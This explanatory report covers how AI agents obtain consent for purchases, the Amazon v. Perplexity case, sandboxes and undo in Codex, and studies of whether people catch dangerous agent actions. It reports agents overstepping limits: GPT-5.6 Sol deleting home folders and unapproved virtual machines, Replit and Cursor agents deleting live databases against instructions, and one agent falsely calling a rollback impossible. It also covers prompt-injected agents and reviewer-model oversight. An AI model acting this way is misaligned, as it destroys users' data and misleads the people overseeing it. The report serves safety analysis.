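The browser could also require confirmation, because every call passes through it. It could show its own prompt outside the web page, where neither the site nor an agent confined to the page could click it. If the website shows the confirmation inside the page instead, an agent that can click on the page might approve its own request.

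## Whose permission besides the user's does an agent need?

A user who asks an agent to buy shoes has agreed to the purchase, but a bank or card company also has to release the money, and the shop has to accept an agent on its website. Neither the payment company nor the shop can see the conversation in which the user made the request. Payment companies are trying to address this with signed records of what the user agreed to. Amazon has been trying in court since November 2025 to keep an agent made by the AI company Perplexity out of its store.

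### How a payment can carry proof of consent

When someone clicks "buy" on a shop's website, the shop and the bank treat the click as consent. An agent's click is weaker evidence of consent, because the agent may have misunderstood the user or followed a planted instruction. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, therefore uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user authorised. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that secret key and that the text has not changed since.

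AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate states what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate states how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account. It goes to the companies that process the payment and to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, that holds the user's payment details.

If the user is there to confirm the purchase, it works like this:

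1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed list of the items and the total price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no AI model involved.
3. The user reads the details there and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs the mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
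5. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks that the mandate matches the basket and then takes the payment.

Both mandates contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's signed list, so a thief can't use a stolen payment mandate for a different basket. This is stronger than a confirmation form in MCP because the shop can check the signature itself, while an MCP server has to rely on the host's report that the user said yes.

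The signature is only as trustworthy as the screen that produced it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the company that makes the agent to run the trusted surface inside its own app and sign with its own key instead of the user's. The shop then relies on the company's assurance that the user agreed. The company must keep the key where the agent can't use it, since a hijacked agent could otherwise approve its own purchases.

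### A purchase the agent makes later

Suppose a user tells an agent to "buy these shoes if they fall below 80 euros before Friday". There is no basket to approve yet, so the user approves limits instead. The agent must first restate what it thinks the user wants. The trusted surface then shows the limits and, once the user approves them, signs a pair of "open" mandates. These contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.

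| What the user said or meant | What the open mandates contain | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| "These shoes", one pair | Acceptable product codes and a quantity of one | The shop |
| From a shop the user trusts | A list of permitted shops | The shop and the credential provider |
| "Below 80 euros" | A maximum payment of 7,999 cents | The credential provider |
| "Before Friday" | A latest payment date | The credential provider |

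On Wednesday the price falls to €76. The agent fills a basket, the shop signs the list, and the agent uses its own key to sign a second pair of mandates for that exact basket. The shop and the credential provider compare these with the limits the user approved. If either finds a limit its software doesn't recognise, it must reject the mandate. After a successful purchase, the shop signs a receipt for the order and the payment processor signs one for the payment.

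An agent can make mistakes when it turns the user's words into limits. AP2's limit on the amount applies to the whole payment, and the specification defines no separate limit on the price of an item. If delivery costs €5, the total is €81 and the credential provider refuses to pay, although the shoes cost less than €80. If the agent raises the limit to €85 to allow for delivery, it could buy the shoes for €84 from a shop that delivers free. The agent can also get the deadline wrong, because the documentation's example gives times in UTC, and midnight in UTC is already one or two o'clock on Friday morning in Berlin.

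The user may not notice such a mistake on the approval screen. In the sample open mandate in AP2's documentation, the shoe's size appears only in the product code, not in its title. A user shown only titles could approve the wrong size without noticing.

### What remains open to dispute

If the agent pays €95 or buys boots, the mandates show that the purchase went beyond what the user approved. They help much less when a purchase fits the limits but the user is still unhappy. The shoes might be the wrong size because the agent chose the wrong code on Monday, they might be counterfeit, or the shop might not accept returns. AP2 doesn't define a limit that would let the user require a right to return. The mandates record what the user approved on the screen, but not what the user originally asked for.

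The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they try to limit what a hijacked agent can spend. A planted review might persuade the agent to choose the worse of two permitted pairs, but if the other parties carry out their checks, it couldn't make the agent send €500 to a stranger.

Duplicate purchases are harder to prevent. The specification forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the first attempt. But a hijacked agent might break that rule and buy two pairs for a user who wanted one, each within the limit. AP2's documentation recommends that ordinary code guard the agent's key, and it allows but does not require credential providers and card networks to reject overlapping purchases.

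A shop that isn't sure what the user wants can refuse the agent's mandate and ask the user to approve the purchase directly, as with an ordinary confirmed purchase. This protects both the shop and the user, but if the user doesn't answer before Friday, the agent can't buy the shoes.

### Other payment schemes

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol and a feature for buying things in ChatGPT in September 2025. In that first version, the user confirmed the order in ChatGPT, and a payment provider issued a token that worked for one shop, up to a maximum amount, for a limited time. The shop could accept or decline the order and handled payment, delivery and returns as usual.

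The token limits what a mistaken or hijacked agent can spend, as an AP2 payment mandate does. But the scheme's first version didn't give the shop a separate statement, signed by the user, listing the items they had approved. This made the scheme easier for shops to adopt but less useful as evidence in a dispute. It was also designed for users who confirm each order, whereas AP2 was meant from the start to cover purchases made while the user is absent.

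The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay, from 2025, gives registered agents special card tokens. Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google, according to Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, also from 2025, has the agent sign its requests to a shop's website so the shop can distinguish Visa-approved agents from unknown bots. Unlike AP2's mandates, this identifies the agent but doesn't establish whether the user wants the purchase.

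These schemes may converge. Google announced that it gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026 and released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made in the user's absence. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that one FIDO working group will draw on both AP2 and Verifiable Intent to write payment specifications, while another will work on how users delegate actions to agents.

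There is little evidence so far of how much people use any of this. More than 60 firms backed AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, but that figure doesn't measure purchases. The protocol is also still changing. Version 0.2 replaced the launch version's "intent" and "cart" mandates with open and closed checkout mandates. The documentation still has inconsistencies, such as defining the maximum payment in whole cents but giving 100.50 as an example.

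### Amazon v. Perplexity

A valid payment doesn't oblige a shop to let an agent use its site. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026).

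Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop, and sued in November 2025 under a Californian anti-hacking law and its main federal counterpart, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in that case that a website could revoke an outside company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company.

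On 9 March 2026, a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is pending. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had used Comet to enter customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*. The Ninth Circuit soon suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

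At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested, as an analogy, that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the main holding that, however advanced the assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer accessed Amazon, using the tool on their own computer, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its servers. The court was also concerned that Amazon's reading of a criminal law could expose ordinary users to prosecution for using an agent.

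On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Amazon then shifted its main argument from hacking law to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to.

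### Does a customer's login authorise the agent?

Perplexity argues that the customer is entitled to use the account and may choose a tool to help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported this view in court. It argues that customers operate the assistant, so Perplexity itself accesses nothing. On this view, an agent that compares prices in someone's account is more like a browser than an intruder.

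Amazon calls Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Amazon's best argument is that an agent is a continuing service from another company. A browser displays the page and leaves the decisions to the customer, while Comet's assistant sends pictures of the customer's account to Perplexity and follows the instructions that come back. Amazon never agreed to this, and the customer may not realise how much information leaves the computer.

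The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity only on the meaning of "access" and only on the evidence before it. The opinion sets no general rules for agents and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. Where the agent runs may matter a great deal. OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, so the customer's machine never contacts the shop's site. A court could find that OpenAI had accessed the site, and Amazon might make the same argument about Comet if it can show that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly.

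The ruling also doesn't give agents a right to enter websites. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks what happens to the customers if Perplexity isn't liable. A company that can't sue the agent's maker for hacking might accuse its own customers of breaking their contracts, though blocking the agent or closing an account would be easier.

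Goldman also cites a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. Perplexity could therefore lose the case on other grounds even if it wins the argument about hacking.

### Must an agent identify itself?

Amazon complained that Comet's assistant didn't disclose when it was shopping for a customer, and now makes the same complaint about Muse. According to Constantin, an Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that services that shop for customers should "operate openly" and accept a shop's decision not to take part. The spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps, which work with the restaurants whose meals they sell.

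*Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wanted to stifle competition with its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. One of Amazon's objections to Muse, that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, gives some support to the commercial part of this argument. A shop can easily exclude an agent that identifies itself, whether the shop is worried about security or advertising revenue.

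The August ruling didn't settle whether agents must identify themselves, because the court decided the case on the question of who had accessed the site. A shop can require identification in its terms, but this is hard to enforce when an agent uses the customer's browser and cookies. Visa's signed requests would help only if agents chose to use them.

There is a good safety argument for requiring agents to identify themselves. A shop that can tell agents from people can take precautions for agents alone, such as asking for a fresh sign-in before a large order or sending the customer a confirmation that the agent can't answer. But if agents had to identify themselves and websites could refuse them for any reason, the largest websites could decide which assistants their customers may use. A law could require identification and also limit the reasons for which a dominant shop may turn agents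 away.

Passwords are a separate concern. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they go into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing them. Both statements could be true if Meta stores the passwords but keeps them from the model. That would protect the passwords from prompt injection, but Meta would still hold the credentials for customers' Amazon accounts.

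### Who pays for the wrong shoes?

No US or European law written specifically for AI agents settles this, so older rules about consent, card payments and sales apply. If a shop sends the wrong item or never delivers, it usually bears the loss, as it would if a person had placed the order. The customer can demand a refund or ask the bank to reverse the card payment.

If the agent picks the wrong pair of shoes within the limits it was given, the loss probably falls on the user first. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but only when another person uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who gave an agent a card to buy shoes will struggle to show that the purchase was unauthorised. The definition also refers to a "person", and a court that applied the Ninth Circuit's reasoning here would treat the agent as a tool and the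 purchase as the cardholder's own. But the Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to computer access, so other courts may see card payments differently.

A user has a better case if the agent exceeded a recorded limit. Under the EU's payment services rules, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the payer's bank must normally refund an unauthorised one. A signed maximum of €79.99 would be good evidence against a charge of €95. AP2's mandates could provide such evidence, although the specification leaves resolving disputes to others.

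The hardest case is a hijacked agent that makes a purchase within its limits. A criminal caused the purchase and the user didn't want it, but every signature is valid and the shop did nothing wrong. The user might bring a claim against the agent's maker for weak defences. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could face such claims over its assistant's actions, and the maker may try to exclude them in its terms of service.

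For small purchases, the right to return goods may matter more than any of these arguments. Consumers in the EU can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so the Berlin user could send the shoes back and usually lose only the postage. That right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for specific dates. If the Lisbon agent books the wrong week at a non-refundable rate, the user has to rely on the hotel's goodwill or a claim against the agent's maker.

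## When can a sandbox or an undo replace a confirmation?

A right to return goods lets a shopper correct an agent's mistake afterwards, so the agent has less need to ask before every small purchase. When an agent works on files and programs, developers can offer similar protection by running it in a sandbox, where commands that exceed set limits fail, or by keeping copies that let the user reverse its changes. Either can replace a confirmation, but only if it covers the harm the confirmation was meant to prevent.

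### The two settings in Codex

OpenAI's Codex has one setting for what a command can reach and another for when the agent must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three sandbox modes. In read-only mode, Codex can look at files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, the usual one for work on the user's own computer, it can also edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder and some temporary folders. The third mode, "danger-full-access", removes the limits on files and network.

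The operating system enforces the limits on every program that a command starts. If the agent runs a test script that tries to delete a folder elsewhere on the disk, the deletion fails, even when neither the agent nor the user knew what the script contained.

The approval policy determines when Codex asks for confirmation. Under "on-request", Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Under "untrusted", it also asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "never", it doesn't ask at all, so only the sandbox limits what it can do.

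| Sandbox and approval policy | What Codex does without asking | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, never ask | Reads files | Private information in those files |
| Workspace-write, ask about untrusted commands | Edits project files and runs commands known to be safe | Project files |
| Workspace-write, ask on request (the standard preset) | Edits project files and runs commands in the workspace | Project files, plus anything the user approves at the boundary |
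| Workspace-write, never ask | The same | Project files |
| Full access, never ask | Anything the user's account on the computer can do | Every file, and every outside service the agent can log in to |

The standard preset also turns off network access, so a command that reads a password file can't send the contents over the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, users can allow access to chosen domains by turning on both network access and the domain filter. Turning on only network access gives commands unrestricted access to the internet.

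Codex combines the sandbox with a form of undo through version control, which stores earlier versions of a project. The recommended mode is workspace-write for folders under version control and read-only for other folders. In workspace-write mode, Codex makes the folder that holds the version history read-only, so the agent can ruin the current files but not the saved versions. OpenAI advises users to save their work to version control before handing over a task, and often afterward.

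### How many questions a boundary removes

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed to leave it. The sandbox therefore removed about 93% of the possible confirmation requests, and no person or model had to judge those actions one by one.

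If the user had to approve the remaining 7%, a task of 300 actions would still interrupt them about 22 times. OpenAI lets a reviewer model answer these requests instead, and in the snapshot Codex stopped to ask the user in only three of the 720 cases.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and the sandbox's configuration. A programmer fixing code offline would see few confirmation prompts, while one who keeps downloading packages would see many. The snapshot also doesn't show how many of the 9,280 actions damaged files inside the workspace.

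People who tire of confirmation prompts may remove the boundary altogether. At OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of users had told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can delete files or send data, this rule removes most of the sandbox's protection. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

A sandbox that is too strict can lead users to turn it off and lose data. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a user who turned on Full Access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. The user then lost about 240 GB of files. A looser sandbox that this person was willing to keep on would have offered more protection.

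### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions

In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their data. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, describes three cases:

- Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. He acknowledged that he had been using Full Access.
- Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost the contents of a live database when the agent ran tests that cleared its tables.
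- Joey Kudish, also a developer, said the agent finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a second agent, which started deleting his home folder. He recovered the files from backups.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said OpenAI had investigated "a handful" of reports of deletions. According to the explanation quoted in Willison (2026), the deletions were most common when users had enabled Full Access without the sandbox or the reviewer model. The model tried to set HOME, which tells programs where the user's personal folder is, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

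Programmers often redirect HOME to a temporary folder so that a test can't change their real settings, then delete that folder afterwards. If the redirection isn't in effect when the cleanup command runs, HOME still refers to the real home folder, so the command deletes that instead. Sottiaux's short account doesn't give the exact sequence of events, but it fits a mistake better than an attempt to do harm.

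In workspace-write mode, this deletion would normally have failed because most of the home folder lies outside the workspace. No reviewer would have had to notice the error. The explanation for the lost home folder does not apply to Lemos's database, which was lost for a different reason.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, had already reported that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though they still did so rarely. In a test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's data, Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5. OpenAI had given earlier models extra written warnings about this problem, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them.

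The card also describes an internal case, which Ticong retells. A user approved the deletion of three named virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and force-deleted the workspaces. This may have destroyed some work that nobody had saved to version control. The user had confirmed a deletion, but not of the machines that Sol deleted.

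Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, quotes the card's explanation that Sol tended to assume actions were allowed unless someone had "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited" them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that, according to OpenAI, telling the model to be especially persistent made this worse. Developers often write such instructions for long unattended tasks, where users are also most tempted to turn off approvals.

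OpenAI first responded by updating the model's standing instructions, steering users toward safer modes and adding safeguards to the harness. Sottiaux also promised a detailed post-mortem within days, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.

Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* summarises a later follow-up, which attributed the deletions to cleanup commands that reused settings such as HOME. OpenAI told Codex to stop reusing them, improved its automatic checks on risky deletions and added safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports, citing The Decoder, that OpenAI also removed a way for users to turn on Full Access by accident. Some affected users may therefore have been working without a sandbox unintentionally.

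Newer models seem to be more careful. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But complaints continue. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd*, lasertiger reports that GPT-6 Sol wrecked a server's core software when asked only to restart it, at a cost of more than $10,000. This is one user's unconfirmed account.

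### Live databases

The best-known earlier case dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a service that lets people create programs by describing them. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then said a rollback couldn't restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it did.

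An agent's statement about whether an action is reversible is therefore poor evidence. Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one. This gave the agent a kind of sandbox, where it could practise on expendable data.

In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, a software company. According to *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (Vaughan, 2026), the agent could read all the user's files and found an access token for the company's hosting service among them. It sent the deletion request with a single command, without confirmation. The agent guessed even though PocketOS had written a rule telling it never to do so.

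Codex's standard preset would have stopped that command at the network boundary and asked the user. A sandbox on a programmer's computer can't protect a remote database once the agent has a network connection and a working password. It is safer to give the agent a token that can't delete anything.

### What 290 reports have in common

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The reports covered 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The researchers classified 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

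People rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong, so the study can't show how often agents damage files. It is better evidence of how the damage happens. Many of the reported incidents had more than one cause.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | Wrong actions (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| The harness | 218 | Safeguards that failed (147), rules too rigid for the task (130) |
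| The user's review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), prompts that didn't show an action's effects (31) |

In most of the 105 reports involving the user, the user had switched to automatic approval, so nobody had looked at the action. Zhong and colleagues attribute this largely to approval fatigue. When prompts did appear, they often showed a command but not what it would do. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" approves everything in that script, which the prompt doesn't display.

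The harness often failed because it checked the text of commands. A rule that blocks the usual deletion command, "rm", doesn't block a Python program that deletes the same file. The same problem could limit OpenAI's new checks on deletions, unless they examine what happens to the files.

Some products also offer to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside it. The study lists Cursor among the products that allow this even though their sandbox is on by default. Vaughan describes the agent at PocketOS as having no sandbox, so the sandbox may have been missing from that version or bypassed.

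In 42% of the incidents and attacks of known scope, the harm reached beyond the project folder. A sandbox like the one in Codex's standard preset could have prevented much of that harm. It would have done little about the other 58%, where the damage was to files the agent had to be allowed to edit.

Where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 31% of cases were easy to repair and 29% took substantial effort. In the remaining 40%, some or all of the loss was permanent. Better ways to undo changes could therefore help with many of the cases that a sandbox doesn't cover.

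### Making permanent actions reversible

Version control is the easiest kind of undo for programmers. Git, the most widely used system, stores a copy of the project each time someone makes a commit, and restoring a deleted file from the last commit takes seconds. But Git doesn't protect work done since that commit, files outside the project, or files the user has told it to ignore, which often include passwords and large datasets.

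A snapshot records the state of a folder or a whole disk at one moment, including files that Git ignores. If the agent ruins something, the user can restore the snapshot. But restoring a whole disk also erases anything the user has done since the snapshot, such as an hour of writing in another program.

With staging, the agent works on a separate layer and the original files stay unchanged. The user looks at the result and accepts or discards it. The user still confirms, but answers one question about actual changes instead of many about commands. "The cleanup deleted 14 source files" is much easier to judge than a line of code that might delete them.

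Delayed sending applies the same idea to messages. Gmail's "Undo Send" gives the sender up to 30 seconds to cancel an email. That is long enough for someone to catch a typo, but it doesn't help when an agent sends email while its user is asleep. A harness could hold the agent's messages until morning, but then a colleague who needed a hotel address that night wouldn't get it in time.

All these methods depend on someone noticing the mistake while the undo still works. In the study, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes how a Gemini agent treated failed commands as successful and went on to delete more files. He asks whether the logs contain enough information for a person to repair the damage. A list of changes recorded by the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves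 files, is more reliable than the agent's summary.

### A filesystem that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues built such a system for Linux, called YoloFS. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original in place. After every command, it takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong, but only the user can make the changes permanent.

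YoloFS requires the user's permission before an agent opens certain files, because once the agent has read a password, a staged copy can't undo that. If a malicious package tries to read the user's login key while the agent is building a program, YoloFS pauses the attempt and prompts the user about that file. If nobody answers in time, it refuses access.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, a code-formatting tool also deleted documentation. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they remained staged, so the user could still reject them.

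Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex asked in all 11 because its sandbox blocked the commands. The researchers didn't count this as success, since the prompt didn't reveal the hidden effect and a user could easily have agreed.

On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS and Codex each needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, 1.3 for GitHub's Copilot and 2.2 for Google's Gemini agent. The agent completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS, about the same as without it.

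These results are promising, but the tests were easy in some ways. The 11 projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file stand out. Each routine task was a single operation, and a program answered the permission prompts. No real users reviewed the staged changes, so the study doesn't show whether people would have caught the three mistakes the agent accepted. In one of them, a deployment script deleted the project's source folder, which might be hard to spot in a list of several hundred changes.

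### What a sandbox can't contain

Staging works for files because the computer controls both the old and new versions. The computer can't take back a sent email, leaked data or a payment.

Secrets have to be protected before the agent can read them. When Codex runs on OpenAI's own computers, it can use passwords and keys while it sets up the project, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work, so the agent can't leak them. This doesn't help with a task that needs a key throughout, such as updating a live website.

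Codex's sandbox doesn't cover connected apps either. Codex always asks for confirmation before it calls a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only, but this helps only if the tool's maker applied the destructive label.

A browser agent does most of its work outside any sandbox. None of the nine steps in the Lisbon task requires changing a file on the user's computer. They all require the network, and access to the mailbox and the hotel's site is enough to complete them. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps the agent away from the user's files, but a booking made there still charges the user's card.

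The agent can sometimes choose a reversible version of the same action. It could book a room with free cancellation before giving up the old one, and save the message to the colleagues as a draft. A mistake about the dates would then cost nothing if the user noticed it before the cancellation deadline. But flexible rates are often higher, and the user may not want to pay extra to guard against the agent's mistakes. If the cheapest room is non-refundable, someone has to decide whether free cancellation is worth the higher price before the agent pays.

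## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked?

Most products ask the user before an agent does something irreversible, such as paying for a non-refundable room. This protects users only if they notice when something is wrong. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers, and it is discouraging.

### One dangerous command among many

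In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor had hired for a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not that it was about the prompts.

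Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Auto mode's reviewer model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering many approval requests. It could also reflect differences between testers, because each saw only one planted command. Those who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and they might have missed the command at any point.

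Fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood what the commands would do. Others may have trusted the agent, or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. Asking for confirmation less often wouldn't fix any of these problems.

### Would a person add anything to auto mode?

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and it allowed six that they blocked.

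| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that stopped every command that either auto mode or a person objected to would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Asking a person about every command would therefore have raised auto mode's catch rate by only about half a percentage point.

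A second check is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. This suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognise.

The testers had to answer a stream of mostly routine prompts. Someone who sees only a few suspicious requests might read them properly and contribute more. People also know things that a reviewer model may not, such as whether they still need the files in a folder, but the testers had little knowledge of that kind because the project wasn't their own.

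### How far the result applies

Anthropic published the figures in its announcement that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in the outcome. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how obvious the dangers were. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the experiment.

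The testers' background is also unclear. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but "paid developers" in a chart caption. They had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer who did. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily. The experiment is good evidence that people often approve dangerous commands that appear among many routine ones, but weaker evidence of the exact rate, especially for someone guarding a live database they know well.

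### What approval rates show

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but most of what an agent proposes is harmless, so attentive users would also approve most prompts.

Suppose ten out of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful user might reject all ten, along with 20 harmless ones, and approve the other 97%. A user who rejected 30 prompts at random would also approve 97%, but would catch fewer than one of the ten on average.

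Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. The calls came from agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude. Claude made the classifications, and the sample covers different products, so the figure is only a rough guide to Claude Code. It suggests that even an attentive user would approve nearly everything. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argued that an earlier figure of 93% doesn't show users to be irresponsible, because approving every action doesn't fit the way people work with agents.

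The planted command is better evidence of inattention, because the testers should have rejected it. After 50 prompts, they rejected about 5% of dangerous commands, close to the 3% of all prompts that ordinary Claude Code users reject. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but a reviewer who rejects dangerous commands hardly more often than other commands provides almost no protection.

Users respond very differently when Claude Code asks them to approve a plan, rejecting 39% of plans. A plan usually describes the work in words before it starts, so users can compare it with what they wanted. They may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous step in one.

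### Rules that allow nearly everything

Many people avoid some prompts by approving commands in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any command that starts a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case nearly half have such a broad rule, or only of those with rules, in which case about a quarter do.

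62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Zhong and colleagues, who studied reports of lost and damaged files, explain that users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

These settings are clearer evidence than the approval rate that many users don't want to review each action. But they don't measure how many users are in danger, since turning off the prompts inside a well-configured sandbox may be sensible.

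### What programmers report about themselves

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed programmers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. They received 583 responses in August and September and kept 203 after removing incomplete, duplicate, hurried and suspicious ones.

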